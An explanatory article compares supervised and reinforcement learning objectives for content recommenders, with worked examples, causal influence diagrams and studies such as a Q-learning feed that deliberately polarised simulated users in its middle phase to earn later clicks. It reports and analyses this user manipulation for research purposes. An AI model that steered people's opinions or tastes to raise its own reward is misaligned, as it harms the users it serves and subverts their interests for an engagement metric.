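# Reinforcement learning and supervised learning as objectives for content recommendation, and how each fails

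## How a recommender is trained

A recommender chooses which items to show a user, such as posts in a social media feed, songs on a music service or products in an online shop. Engineers usually pick an objective, which is a number to maximize or minimize, and a computer adjusts the system until that number stops improving. They rarely write rules for who should see what. In supervised learning, they fit a model to examples with known answers. Each example is a user and an item, labelled with what the user did or said. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward over a sequence of steps.

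Much of the interest in comparing the two comes from a worry that recommenders will influence their users. A recommender that maximises a measure of users' behaviour over time may score better if the users change, for instance by becoming more likely to keep watching. One that only predicts each user's current interests may score no better after such a change, but it can still narrow what people see, rely on outdated information about them, or change their tastes by accident.

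### From the catalogue to the screen

An app requests recommendations when somebody opens it or swipes to the next item. The catalogue may hold a billion items, too many for a detailed model to score in the time a user will wait. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 industrial papers that report live tests, and gives this conflict between speed and quality as the reason companies split the work into stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from a ByteDance e-commerce team, reports typical sizes for these stages. Retrieval selects thousands of candidates from the catalogue, a fast scoring model cuts them to hundreds, and a more detailed model puts those in their final order, all within a few hundred milliseconds.

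The last stage usually predicts several responses for each candidate and adds them up. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe the arithmetic at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, where a request brings up about 2,000 candidates:

$$u(s,x) = \sum_i w_i \, h_i(s,x)$$

Here $s$ is the request (who is asking, on what device, after which recent actions) and $x$ is an item. Each $h_i$ is one predicted response, such as the chance of a click or a save, and $w_i$ is its weight. The user sees the items with the highest totals. Suppose a click has weight 1 and a save has weight 5. An item with a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a save scores 0.40, so it ranks below an item with chances of 20% and 6%, which scores 0.50. Staff typically set the weights by hand after repeated experiments, because no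 data set records how many clicks a save is worth.

The user then responds by watching, skipping, saving or hiding the item, or by closing the app. The platform logs the item, the circumstances and the response, and uses the log as training examples for the next version of the model. The log contains responses only to items that an earlier recommender showed, so nobody knows how the user would have responded to the others.

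### The supervised objective

Let the log contain $N$ examples. In example $i$, user $u_i$ saw item $x_i$ and gave the response $y_i$, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A model $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ outputs a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from the response. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(u_i,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

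A common loss for yes-or-no responses is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the user clicked, the loss is about 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% chance of a click and about 2.30 if it predicted 10%. These figures are reversed if the user skipped, so correctly predicting a skip lowers the loss as much as correctly predicting a click.

Nothing in the formula chooses an item. That takes a second rule, usually to show the candidate with the highest score:

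$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_\theta(u,x)$$

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) stress in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper on reinforcement learning, that designers, not the learning procedure, decide how a prediction turns into an action. An accurate predictor combined with a rule that picks the item with the best predicted response now, ignoring later effects, is a one-step recommender. Engineers also call such systems greedy or myopic. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a large-scale example from Pinterest's video feed in *RecoMind*. Their supervised model learned from 700 million sessions to predict whether a user would save a video, watch it, watch at least ten seconds of it, hide it or leave. The one-step version of the feed showed the video with the highest predicted chance of a save.

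### The reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning makes the choice of items part of what the system learns. The thing to find is a policy, written $\pi$, the rule by which a recommender picks the next item from what it knows. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over the sessions that would happen if the policy $\pi$ chose the recommendations, so changing the policy changes the sessions being averaged. The supervised formula averages over a fixed log, which the model cannot affect while it trains.

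The remaining terms are easiest to follow on a video feed, where each step $t$ is one video.

The state is the information the recommender has when it chooses what to recommend. In the Pinterest system, it consists of a numerical summary of the user's interests and a list of the most recent videos with the user's response to each. The recommender cannot observe the user's actual mood and tastes.

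An action is the showing of one particular video, out of a catalogue of about 100 million.

The reward $r_t$ is a number computed from the user's response. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) trained a recommender for a music feed with a reward of 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 points for the share of the track the user listened to.

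The transition is the step from one state to the next. The list of recent videos grows by one, and the user may be amused, tire of the subject or leave. Engineers do not know the probabilities of these reactions. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, includes them as unknown dynamics in its definition of the problem. To the extent that a learner discovers them, it does so through the rewards that follow.

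The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. It sets the horizon, which is how many later steps count when the recommender chooses an item. Ben Ayed and colleagues used 0.75, and Matveev and colleagues used 0.9. A reward ten items later keeps about 6% of its weight at 0.75 and about 35% at 0.9. Both systems also stop counting rewards when the session ends, so their "long term" lasts minutes or hours. An objective that covered weeks would need a larger $\gamma$ or longer steps.

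Many methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation from the next state $s'$.

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Suppose a recommender is choosing between two videos, with invented numbers for their rewards. A sensational clip has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 but irritates the user, and the rest of the session is then worth 1.0. A solid explainer has an expected immediate reward of 0.6, and the rest of the session is then worth 2.0. With $\gamma = 0$, the clip is worth more. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the clip is worth 1.55 and the explainer 2.10. The explainer is worth more whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.2.

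Learning by trial on live users would mean showing them many bad videos, so companies look for substitutes. Ben Ayed and colleagues turned their supervised model into a simulated user and let the policy practise on that. For a fifth of its practice choices, the policy sampled from the top-rated quarter of the available videos instead of taking the one it rated highest. Matveev and colleagues trained their policy on old logs and reweighted them: if the new policy would play a logged track twice as often as the old one did, the response to that track counts double. But a simulated user can react only in ways that the supervised model learned from past sessions, and reweighting becomes erratic once the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

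### Learning by trial for a single step

Contextual bandits lie between the two objectives. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler has to pull several arms to find the one that pays best. A contextual bandit observes the situation, takes an action, collects a reward and stops. Matveev and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step, assuming that the next situation does not depend on the last action.

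A bandit adds exploration to supervised prediction, which means it deliberately tries options whose payoff is uncertain. If an app has never shown a user a cooking video, its log contains no sign that the user would enjoy one, and a purely supervised recommender may never learn that they would. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) argues that without exploration, the usual neural recommenders can get stuck in a policy that is worse than one they never tried.

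Pinterest runs an unusual bandit on its home feed, which chooses the weights $w_i$ for each request and leaves the choice of items to the existing ranker. Zhou and colleagues allowed seven values for each of two weights, assigned the 49 combinations at random to part of the traffic, and fitted a model to predict which combination brings the most saves and other responses in each situation. They call the method reinforcement learning, as is common, although they set $\gamma$ to 0 and left out transitions. Matveev and colleagues observe that some deployed recommenders with a reinforcement learning stage, including OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranker's scores and do not optimise long-term reward. One therefore has to know a system's discount factor and where its reward comes from, and not only its label, to tell how far ahead it optimises.

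### Two separate choices: horizon and target

Designers choose a target as well as a horizon. The target can be engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, watch time and likes. It can also be stated interest, meaning what users say in a rating, survey or setting that they want or expect to like. Either can serve as the label $y$ in the supervised formula or the reward $r$ in the reinforcement learning formula.

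The two targets overlap only partly. Christakopoulou and colleagues analysed more than two million interactions for which users of a commercial platform had rated their satisfaction from one to five. The median share of an item watched or read was higher for interactions with higher ratings. But interactions with the same share completed had quite different ratings, so finishing an item is only a rough indication of how satisfied someone was.

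Platforms rely on behaviour mainly because it provides far more data than questionnaires do. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views. Users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which leaves less than one reply per 10,000 views. When a model learns from both kinds of data at once, the replies can have almost no effect on it. The Kuaishou team therefore gave the replies separate parameters, and the Google DeepMind team trained a second model to predict the rating a user would have given.

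| | Target: engagement | Target: stated interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizon: one step** | The supervised baseline of Ben Ayed and colleagues: show the video with the highest predicted chance of a save | The ranking model of Li and colleagues, which learns partly from replies to "Are you satisfied with this video?" |
| **Horizon: many steps** | The policy of Ben Ayed and colleagues: maximise the discounted sum of predicted saves over a session | The policy of Christakopoulou and colleagues, whose reward combines predicted survey ratings with engagement |

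The right-hand column is less pure than the left because both of its systems still use behaviour, and both ask users to judge an item they have already begun or finished. Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of judgement from an interest survey, which asks about longer-lasting preferences.

A supervised predictor of stated interests belongs in the top right cell and a reinforcement learner that maximises engagement in the bottom left, so they differ in both horizon and target. If the two systems treat their users differently, the cause may be the horizon, the target, or both. Only a comparison within a single row or column can separate these causes.

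### Why platforms want a longer horizon

Content platforms earn money from people who stay and come back. Zou and Sun describe the platforms' main goal as loyalty and time spent, which the platforms turn into membership and advertising revenue. When a user leaves, the platform loses all later rewards from that user, and a one-step objective has no term for that loss.

Boredom is the standard example. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a video app that keeps showing a user the topic they have most often watched to the end, until they tire of it. A one-step recommender can do slightly better, because it sees the recent history and may learn that people skip the fifth football video in a row. But it is not trained to hold back the fourth so that the user will still want the fifth. Gilbert and colleagues note that engineers patch the problem with hand-made rules for novelty and diversity.

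Clickbait is the other common example of a problem that a longer horizon can reduce. A misleading thumbnail attracts clicks but disappoints viewers, and a recommender trained on longer-term outcomes can account for that disappointment. A better prediction target can also partly address the problem. A one-step recommender that predicts whether users will finish a video or say they were satisfied, instead of whether they will click, is also less likely to recommend videos with misleading thumbnails.

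The Pinterest experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the horizon, since both versions of the feed aimed at saves. In a randomised test on 40 million users, Ben Ayed and colleagues found that the longer-horizon policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.85%, watches of ten seconds or more by 15.81% and saves by 3.69%. They had described one-step models as prone to repetitive and narrow content, but their measures of diversity did not change, so greater variety, at least as Pinterest measures it, does not explain the gain. The results include no survey of users, so they establish that engagement rose but not whether users were more satisfied.

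It is hard to tell from such totals how the policy achieved the increase. The transition, which lets a policy account for boredom, also covers every other effect a video has on the viewer. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, point out that recommender models generally treat preferences as fixed, although evidence increasingly suggests that people's preferences shift with what they see. A policy that learns from later rewards can respond to those shifts whether or not its designers considered them.

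## Why a reinforcement learner can gain by changing its users

The best-known version of the worry that recommenders will change their users comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell considers social media systems that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He argues that such a system can do better by changing users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable than by supplying what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so making users' views more extreme would increase click-through.

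A recommender can get more clicks from a more predictable user because it chooses which items the user sees. Suppose one reader clicks on half of all political articles, whatever their slant, and another clicks on 90% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Given an even mix, both click half the time. A recommender that has learned their habits still gets clicks on 50% of the articles it shows the first reader, but it gets 90% from the second by showing only left-wing articles. Turning the first reader into the second would therefore raise the click rate. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

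Russell's passage is about content-selection algorithms in general, but his argument applies only to a system that counts later clicks, because a change in somebody's preferences can increase clicks only after it has happened. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2019 talk in which Russell connects the argument to reinforcement learning. He says that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximise reward, and that "the state of the world in this case is your brain".

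Russell also lists political consequences, including a resurgence of fascism. Only evidence from real platforms could support such a large claim, but it is much easier to check whether a reinforcement learner can gain by changing its users.

### A hobby and an outrage topic

Suppose a recommender fills ten places in a feed, one after another, and earns 1 point per click. For each place, it chooses between a hobby topic and an outrage topic. The click rates are invented: the user clicks on the hobby topic with probability 0.5 at every showing, while the probability for the outrage topic starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 after each showing of that topic, up to a maximum of 0.9.

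| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hobby every time** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
| **Outrage every time** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 each | 7.5 |

A one-step recommender shows the hobby because its click probability is 0.5, against 0.4 for the outrage topic. The outrage probability rises only when that topic is shown, so the recommender makes the same choice at every step and gets 5.0 expected clicks over ten steps. A recommender that maximises the ten-step total shows outrage throughout and gets 7.5. Mixing the topics does not help, since replacing one outrage item with a hobby item loses 0.9 expected clicks and gains only 0.5.

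The first outrage item costs a tenth of a click compared with the hobby. The second breaks even, and every later one brings a profit. After three showings both totals stand at 1.5, so a horizon of four steps is already long enough to favour outrage if all steps count equally. With a discount factor, the advantage of outrage over the hobby is

$$-0.1 + 0.1\gamma^2 + 0.2\gamma^3 + 0.3\gamma^4 + 0.4\,(\gamma^5 + \gamma^6 + \gamma^7 + \gamma^8 + \gamma^9)$$

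This is negative for small $\gamma$ and reaches zero at about 0.51, where the learner's choice switches from the hobby to outrage. At 0.75, the value Pinterest used for its video feed, the hobby is worth 1.89 and outrage 2.31. The click rates here are made up, so this example doesn't show that Pinterest's feed behaves this way.

The earlier example of the sensational clip and the solid explainer used the same arithmetic, but there a longer horizon favored the video that left the user happier. In both cases the objective only adds up clicks, so it doesn't distinguish whether a user clicks more because the feed improved or because their tastes changed.

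### Causal influence diagrams and the control incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to find such opportunities without knowing any click rates. It uses a causal influence diagram, a map of the variables in a decision problem with arrows for cause and effect. One variable is the decision, which the system chooses. One or more are utilities, which the system maximises. The rest describe the world. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends directly on the first, and an arrow into the decision marks something the system knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

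One of their examples is a system that selects posts for a user. The main chain of arrows runs:

$$\text{original opinions} \rightarrow \text{model of opinions} \rightarrow \text{posts} \rightarrow \text{influenced opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

The posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. Another arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because a post's content also affects whether people click on it.

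A system has an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, on a variable if its decision can change the variable and that change affects its utility. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would benefit if its opponent resigned at once but has no control incentive here because no move can bring this about. Similarly, a recommender might score higher if its users had arrived with different opinions, but its posts come too late to change those. The term describes which changes would raise the system's score and doesn't imply that the system wants anything.

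The exact definition uses a hypothetical. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable in question and $U$ the total utility. Keep the system's actual decision, but give $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. Everitt and colleagues write the resulting utility as $U_{X_d}$. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\big]$$

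where both averages take as given whatever the system observed before choosing.

The outrage topic passes this test if we treat the whole ten-step plan as one decision. The best plan shows ten outrage items and earns 7.5 clicks. If the user saw the same ten items but had the preferences that ten hobby items would have produced, they would click on each with probability 0.4, for a total of 4.0 clicks. The other 3.5 clicks come from the change in the user's preferences.

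Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so swapping in a different value of $X$ changes nothing. When there is such a path, they construct a case in which each variable on it copies the one before, so the decision affects the utility only through $X$. In the recommendation diagram, the user's influenced opinions lie on such a path.

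The criterion is more informative when it finds no path, because that rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that some numbers would produce an incentive. Suppose the click rate for the outrage topic could never rise above 0.45. Showing the topic would still change the user, and the diagram would look the same. But the best plan would be to show ten hobby items, whose click rate does not depend on that change, so the incentive would disappear. Everitt and colleagues also note that their method cannot compare the strengths of different incentives and requires knowing which variables affect which.

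If posts change a user's opinions but those opinions don't affect the utility, the change is a side effect and there is no control incentive, however large the change. A designer might therefore try to cut either the link from posts to opinions or the link from opinions to utility. The designer can do little about the first link, but the second depends on the objective. Carey and colleagues suggest cutting the second by rewarding the clicks that a frozen preference model predicts.

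### When a learner would act on the incentive

A reinforcement learner can gain by changing its users only if its recommendations influence what they like, and users can limit that influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which passive users, who click on whatever they receive, drift far from their initial opinions, while users who click less as they drift stay closer to theirs. The platform earns most from the passive users. In a related model of a social network, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that users who adapt their clicking can stop recommendations from directly affecting their opinions in the long run. These users consume less as a result, but some would still be better off. Both results depend on people noticing that their views are changing and minding it, which is hard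 to do while scrolling through videos.

The new preferences must also bring in more reward than the old ones. There is some evidence for this in politics. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines an experiment with a simulation, whose results closely match (a correlation of 0.97). Users with more extreme views engaged more actively, so a ranking that rewarded engagement made extreme content more visible to everyone else. But this compares people who already differ, and a moderate whose views become more extreme because of a feed may not become as active as someone who already held extreme views.

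The extra reward has to arrive soon enough to count. If each showing raised the outrage topic's click rate by 0.01 instead of 0.1, outrage would earn less than the hobby over ten steps and would need 21 showings to match it. Even in a session that never ended, outrage would earn more only if $\gamma$ exceeded about 0.91. An objective that stops counting reward when the user closes the app, as the Pinterest and music feeds' objectives do, therefore misses the gain from slow changes in taste.

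The learner also needs enough data and capacity to discover all this. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis assumes a system "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. A real learner has to separate the effect of one recommendation on clicks many steps later from the effects of friends, news and the time of year on users' tastes. If the recommendation's effect is small, noise may hide it, and the learner will gain more from matching present tastes better. A policy trained on a simulated user, as Pinterest's was, can learn to exploit a shift in taste only if the simulation reproduces that shift.

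We therefore cannot infer from a higher score that a recommender has changed anybody. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user whose preferences never change and who leave after the first item they dislike. The first type likes category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. The second likes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.81. A one-step recommender always shows B, because an average user is more likely to enjoy it, and users like 4.01 items on average before they leave. The optimal policy, which plans ahead, always shows A. Half the users leave almost at once, but the others stay so long that the average rises to 9.55.

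### A learner that polarised its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tests whether a standard learner would find such a strategy by itself. It defines user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations, as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

Their diagram extends the one above over many steps and adds a hidden variable for the user's actual interests, separate from the recorded clicks. To show why this variable is needed, they imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics next. In the diagram, a path runs from a recommendation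 through the hidden interests to later clicks and rewards, so a recommender can get more reward by changing interests that it never observes or models.

For the experiment they built a small political news feed with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The recommender chose 30 articles in a row for each user and received 1 point for every click. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the last click counted almost as much as the first. Five simulated users began with these probabilities of clicking on an article:

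| Simulated user | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong left** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Moderate left** | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Centrist** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Moderate right** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| **Strong right** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The simulation changed users in only one way. Whenever a left-wing user received a right-wing article, it multiplied that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that was above 1 on average, capping the chance at 0.75. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist never changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which reported that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation.

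The recommender had no access to the rule or the probabilities. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked on. It learned by Q-learning, which corrects its estimates of the action values $Q(s,a)$ after every step. Large platforms would use a neural network to store these estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version because it provably converges on the best policy, so a harmless result could not be explained by the learner's failure to find that policy.

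They then ran the finished policy 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, and the responses revealed which kind of user it was serving. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users it followed the same pattern, with left and right swapped.

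The order makes sense because polarising a user gains more clicks when more articles remain. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one initially loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 20 articles remain, this produces a net gain once it raises the chance of a click on each left-wing article by more than 0.015. With only five left, the increase would have to exceed 0.06.

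Unlike with the other users, the policy did not act to polarise the centrist user and mainly followed that user's initial preferences, so it had probably not just learned to show everyone one-sided articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the policy on four users who had not appeared in training, including some with stronger leanings and some who disliked the centrist source, and found the same three phases.

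### How much the experiment proves

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect of opposing articles into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can find and use a way to change users when one exists, but not whether real readers can be changed this way. The simulated users also stayed for all 30 articles, even during the long run of material they disliked, whereas real users might have closed the app. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is highly abstract, and they call for tests with more sources, longer sessions and more realistic reactions.

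A cruder recommender earned a similar total reward to the reinforcement learner. This baseline chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept showing whichever source had the best click rate so far, much as a simple bandit would. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner arrived at the polarising policy every time they retrained it, even though a policy without deliberate polarisation would have done nearly as well. One can also conclude that deliberate polarisation gained little, so a small loss, such as a few users leaving, might have outweighed the gain.

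The baseline also polarised users by accident, because a third of its random articles, or about three of the first ten, came from the source opposed to the user's views. It then gained from that polarisation, so the similar totals do not show how much this added.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definitions suggest a better test. They call tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing users' interests. They say a system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not change users. Training the learner again with the polarisation rule switched off would measure this difference. The results for the centrist give a partial answer, because the centrist was the only user the rule did not affect.

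### Why this is not tampering with the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this transition tampering, because the policy in their simulation changed how likely the user was to click, which is part of the transition. They don't consider it reward tampering, a problem AI safety researchers had already studied. The two are easy to confuse because the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a point, which makes the user look like part of the reward function. A recommender would be tampering with its reward function if it found a way to make each click count for ten points. In the simulation, a click was always worth 1 point, and every click really happened.

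Because of this difference, several proposed solutions to reward-function tampering do not transfer to recommenders. In the standard account of such tampering, the correct setting of the reward does not depend on what the system does, and the system gains by corrupting its own estimate of that setting. The proposed solutions remove this gain, but they assume that the hidden setting at one step has no effect on what the system observes at the next. In a recommender, the hidden variable is the user's interests and the observations are the user's clicks, which are useful for recommendation only if they depend on those interests. Inspecting the reward code would not reveal a fault either, because the code does what its designers intended.

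The boundary between changing users and rewriting the reward is less sharp for other objectives. If designers told a system to give people whatever they want, its success would be measured against those wants, so changing them would come much closer to rewriting the reward. When the objective is fixed as a count of clicks, Kasirzadeh and Evans's description seems right.

### Simulations with other kinds of users

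Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), was prompted by an early version of the tampering study but used different assumptions and reached a different result. Sparr placed each user on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and sorted content into seven political categories. Content close to a user's position pulled the user towards it, while distant content pushed the user away. Users could leave if they received too much content that did not interest them. The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning. It gained 1 point per click and lost 1 point if the user left.

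This learner did not drive people to the extremes. On average it recommended no far-left or far-right content, and extreme views became rarer among the 1,000 test users. But Sparr observes that users gathered around two positions, one on each side, which could still be called polarisation. The learner's click rate was 60%, against 61% for a simple baseline that sampled content for a while and then stuck with the most popular category. The learner lost 15% of users, compared with 20% for the baseline.

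The recommender probably had little to gain by moving users to the extremes, because extreme users clicked no more than moderate ones. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the content and the user, along with some fixed traits. A far-left user shown far-left content clicks about as often as a centrist shown centrist content, so moving someone from the centre to the edge loses clicks during the move and gains none afterwards. A further experiment supports this explanation, because when Sparr changed the reward to count only clicks on far-left and far-right content, the learner did move users to both ends of the scale, although it lost nearly half of the centrists.

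The two studies disagree largely because they model clicks differently, and that choice can determine the outcome before any learning begins. Suppose positions run from −1 to 1 and engagement is the product of the user's position and the item's. A user and item both at 0.9 then score 0.81, while a user and item both at 0.3 score only 0.09, so extreme users are far more valuable to the recommender. If engagement depends only on how close the two positions are, both pairs score the same.

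More recent work has mostly explored the case in which users with extreme opinions engage more. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) summarises earlier models in which recommenders tuned purely for engagement steer users towards extreme positions, which in turn increase engagement. Its own design plans over an unlimited horizon and adds penalties for polarisation and for large departures from the opinions users would have held without recommendations. The platform has to choose how heavily to weigh those penalties. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 users over 30 steps, repeats this 200 times, and varies how diverse the recommendations are. It finds a trade-off between engagement and low polarisation, assuming that people engage more with content that matches their opinions. A simulation by a Berkeley-led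 team that includes Russell also found recommenders that manipulated users' preferences, according to the website of CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates users with language models instead of formulas for opinion change. In networks of 100 simulated users, recommendations increased polarisation over 200 steps. They also increased the amount of content users saw, and the effect on polarisation shrank but did not disappear when the comparison held that amount constant. Part of the effect therefore came from the number of posts rather than their selection. Because the recommenders follow fixed mechanisms, the study tests whether recommendations can change simulated opinions, not whether a learner rewarded for engagement would learn to change them.

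## Why a predictor of interests does not gain by changing them

Ordinary supervised training does not push a recommender to make users more predictable, because it fits the model to responses that users have already given. Russell's point about predictable users can still seem to apply, because a model that predicts clicks does best with users who are easy to predict. If someone clicks on a random half of the items they see, no model can get its average logarithmic loss below about 0.69. If they click on a random 90%, a model can reach about 0.33. Making the first person as predictable as the second would cut the loss by about half.

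### Labels that are already fixed

Suppose a reader skips an outrage article on Monday, and the platform trains its model on Tuesday. The log contains the reader, the article and the label 0 for the skip. If the model predicts a 40% chance of a click, its loss on this example is 0.51, and lowering the prediction to 30% reduces the loss to 0.36. The model's outputs on Tuesday can't change Monday's skip into a click or make Monday's reader more predictable, so the loss falls only if the predictions get closer to the recorded responses.

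Training software works out each adjustment from the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters the opposite way. For the supervised objective, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(u_i,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear in the formula only inside the prediction $f_\theta$. In practice they also affect what people see next week, and so the clicks in next week's log, but the formula has no term for this effect. It treats every user, item and response in the log as a constant.

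The rule for choosing items could bring later effects back in, but a one-step rule leaves them out too, as in the hobby-and-outrage example.

This argument holds whether the label records a click or an answer to "Are you interested in this topic?" But a reinforcement learner rewarded for satisfaction ratings over a year could gain by lowering its users' standards. The protection therefore comes from the fixed labels and the short horizon rather than from asking people about their interests, though asking may have other benefits.

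### Absent and hidden incentives

Platforms usually retrain a recommender on logs that its earlier recommendations influenced. Over many rounds, the recommender could lower its loss by making users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for this situation. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. A present incentive is hidden from a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour no more often than by chance, even with unlimited training and capacity.

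A predictor trained on a single fixed log has no incentive to change users, because its predictions cannot alter the data. Repeated retraining creates that incentive, but ordinary training does not lead the predictor to act on it.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is greater than 0.25, a learner that minimized its total error over time would gain by making the worse prediction.

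Models trained with standard gradient descent did not learn to do this. The updates pull the second prediction towards zero, the average of the numbers seen so far, and do not depend on the next value of the first number. Krueger and colleagues also found training procedures that do produce this behaviour, so changing how a model is trained can reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss function stays the same.

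### Scoring by a frozen preference model

A short horizon has costs, as the Pinterest experiment suggests, and Everitt and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive that does not depend on one. They would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. This is a frozen preference model. In their diagram, the path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks gives way to

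$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{predicted clicks} \leftarrow \text{model of original opinions}$$

The posts still influence the user's opinions, but now only as a side effect, because no path leads from those opinions to the utility. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still gains by finding posts that the user would have liked with their original opinions.

In the hobby-and-outrage example, a frozen model would score every outrage item at 0.4, however many the user had already seen. Ten outrage items would score 4.0 in total and ten hobby items 5.0. A recommender using these scores would therefore show hobby items, even if it planned all ten steps together, although outrage items would bring more real clicks.

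The proposal requires the model to predict whether the *original* user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered that post on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest either training the model on responses from users who were each shown only one post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another.

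A model can break this condition in at least two ways. One is to take the user's recent history as an input, as most modern recommenders do. The model could then learn that the click rate for outrage rises from 0.4 to 0.9 as the user is shown more of it. A recommender that planned ahead would again gain by raising that rate, because the posts it showed would change the history, and the history would change the predicted clicks.

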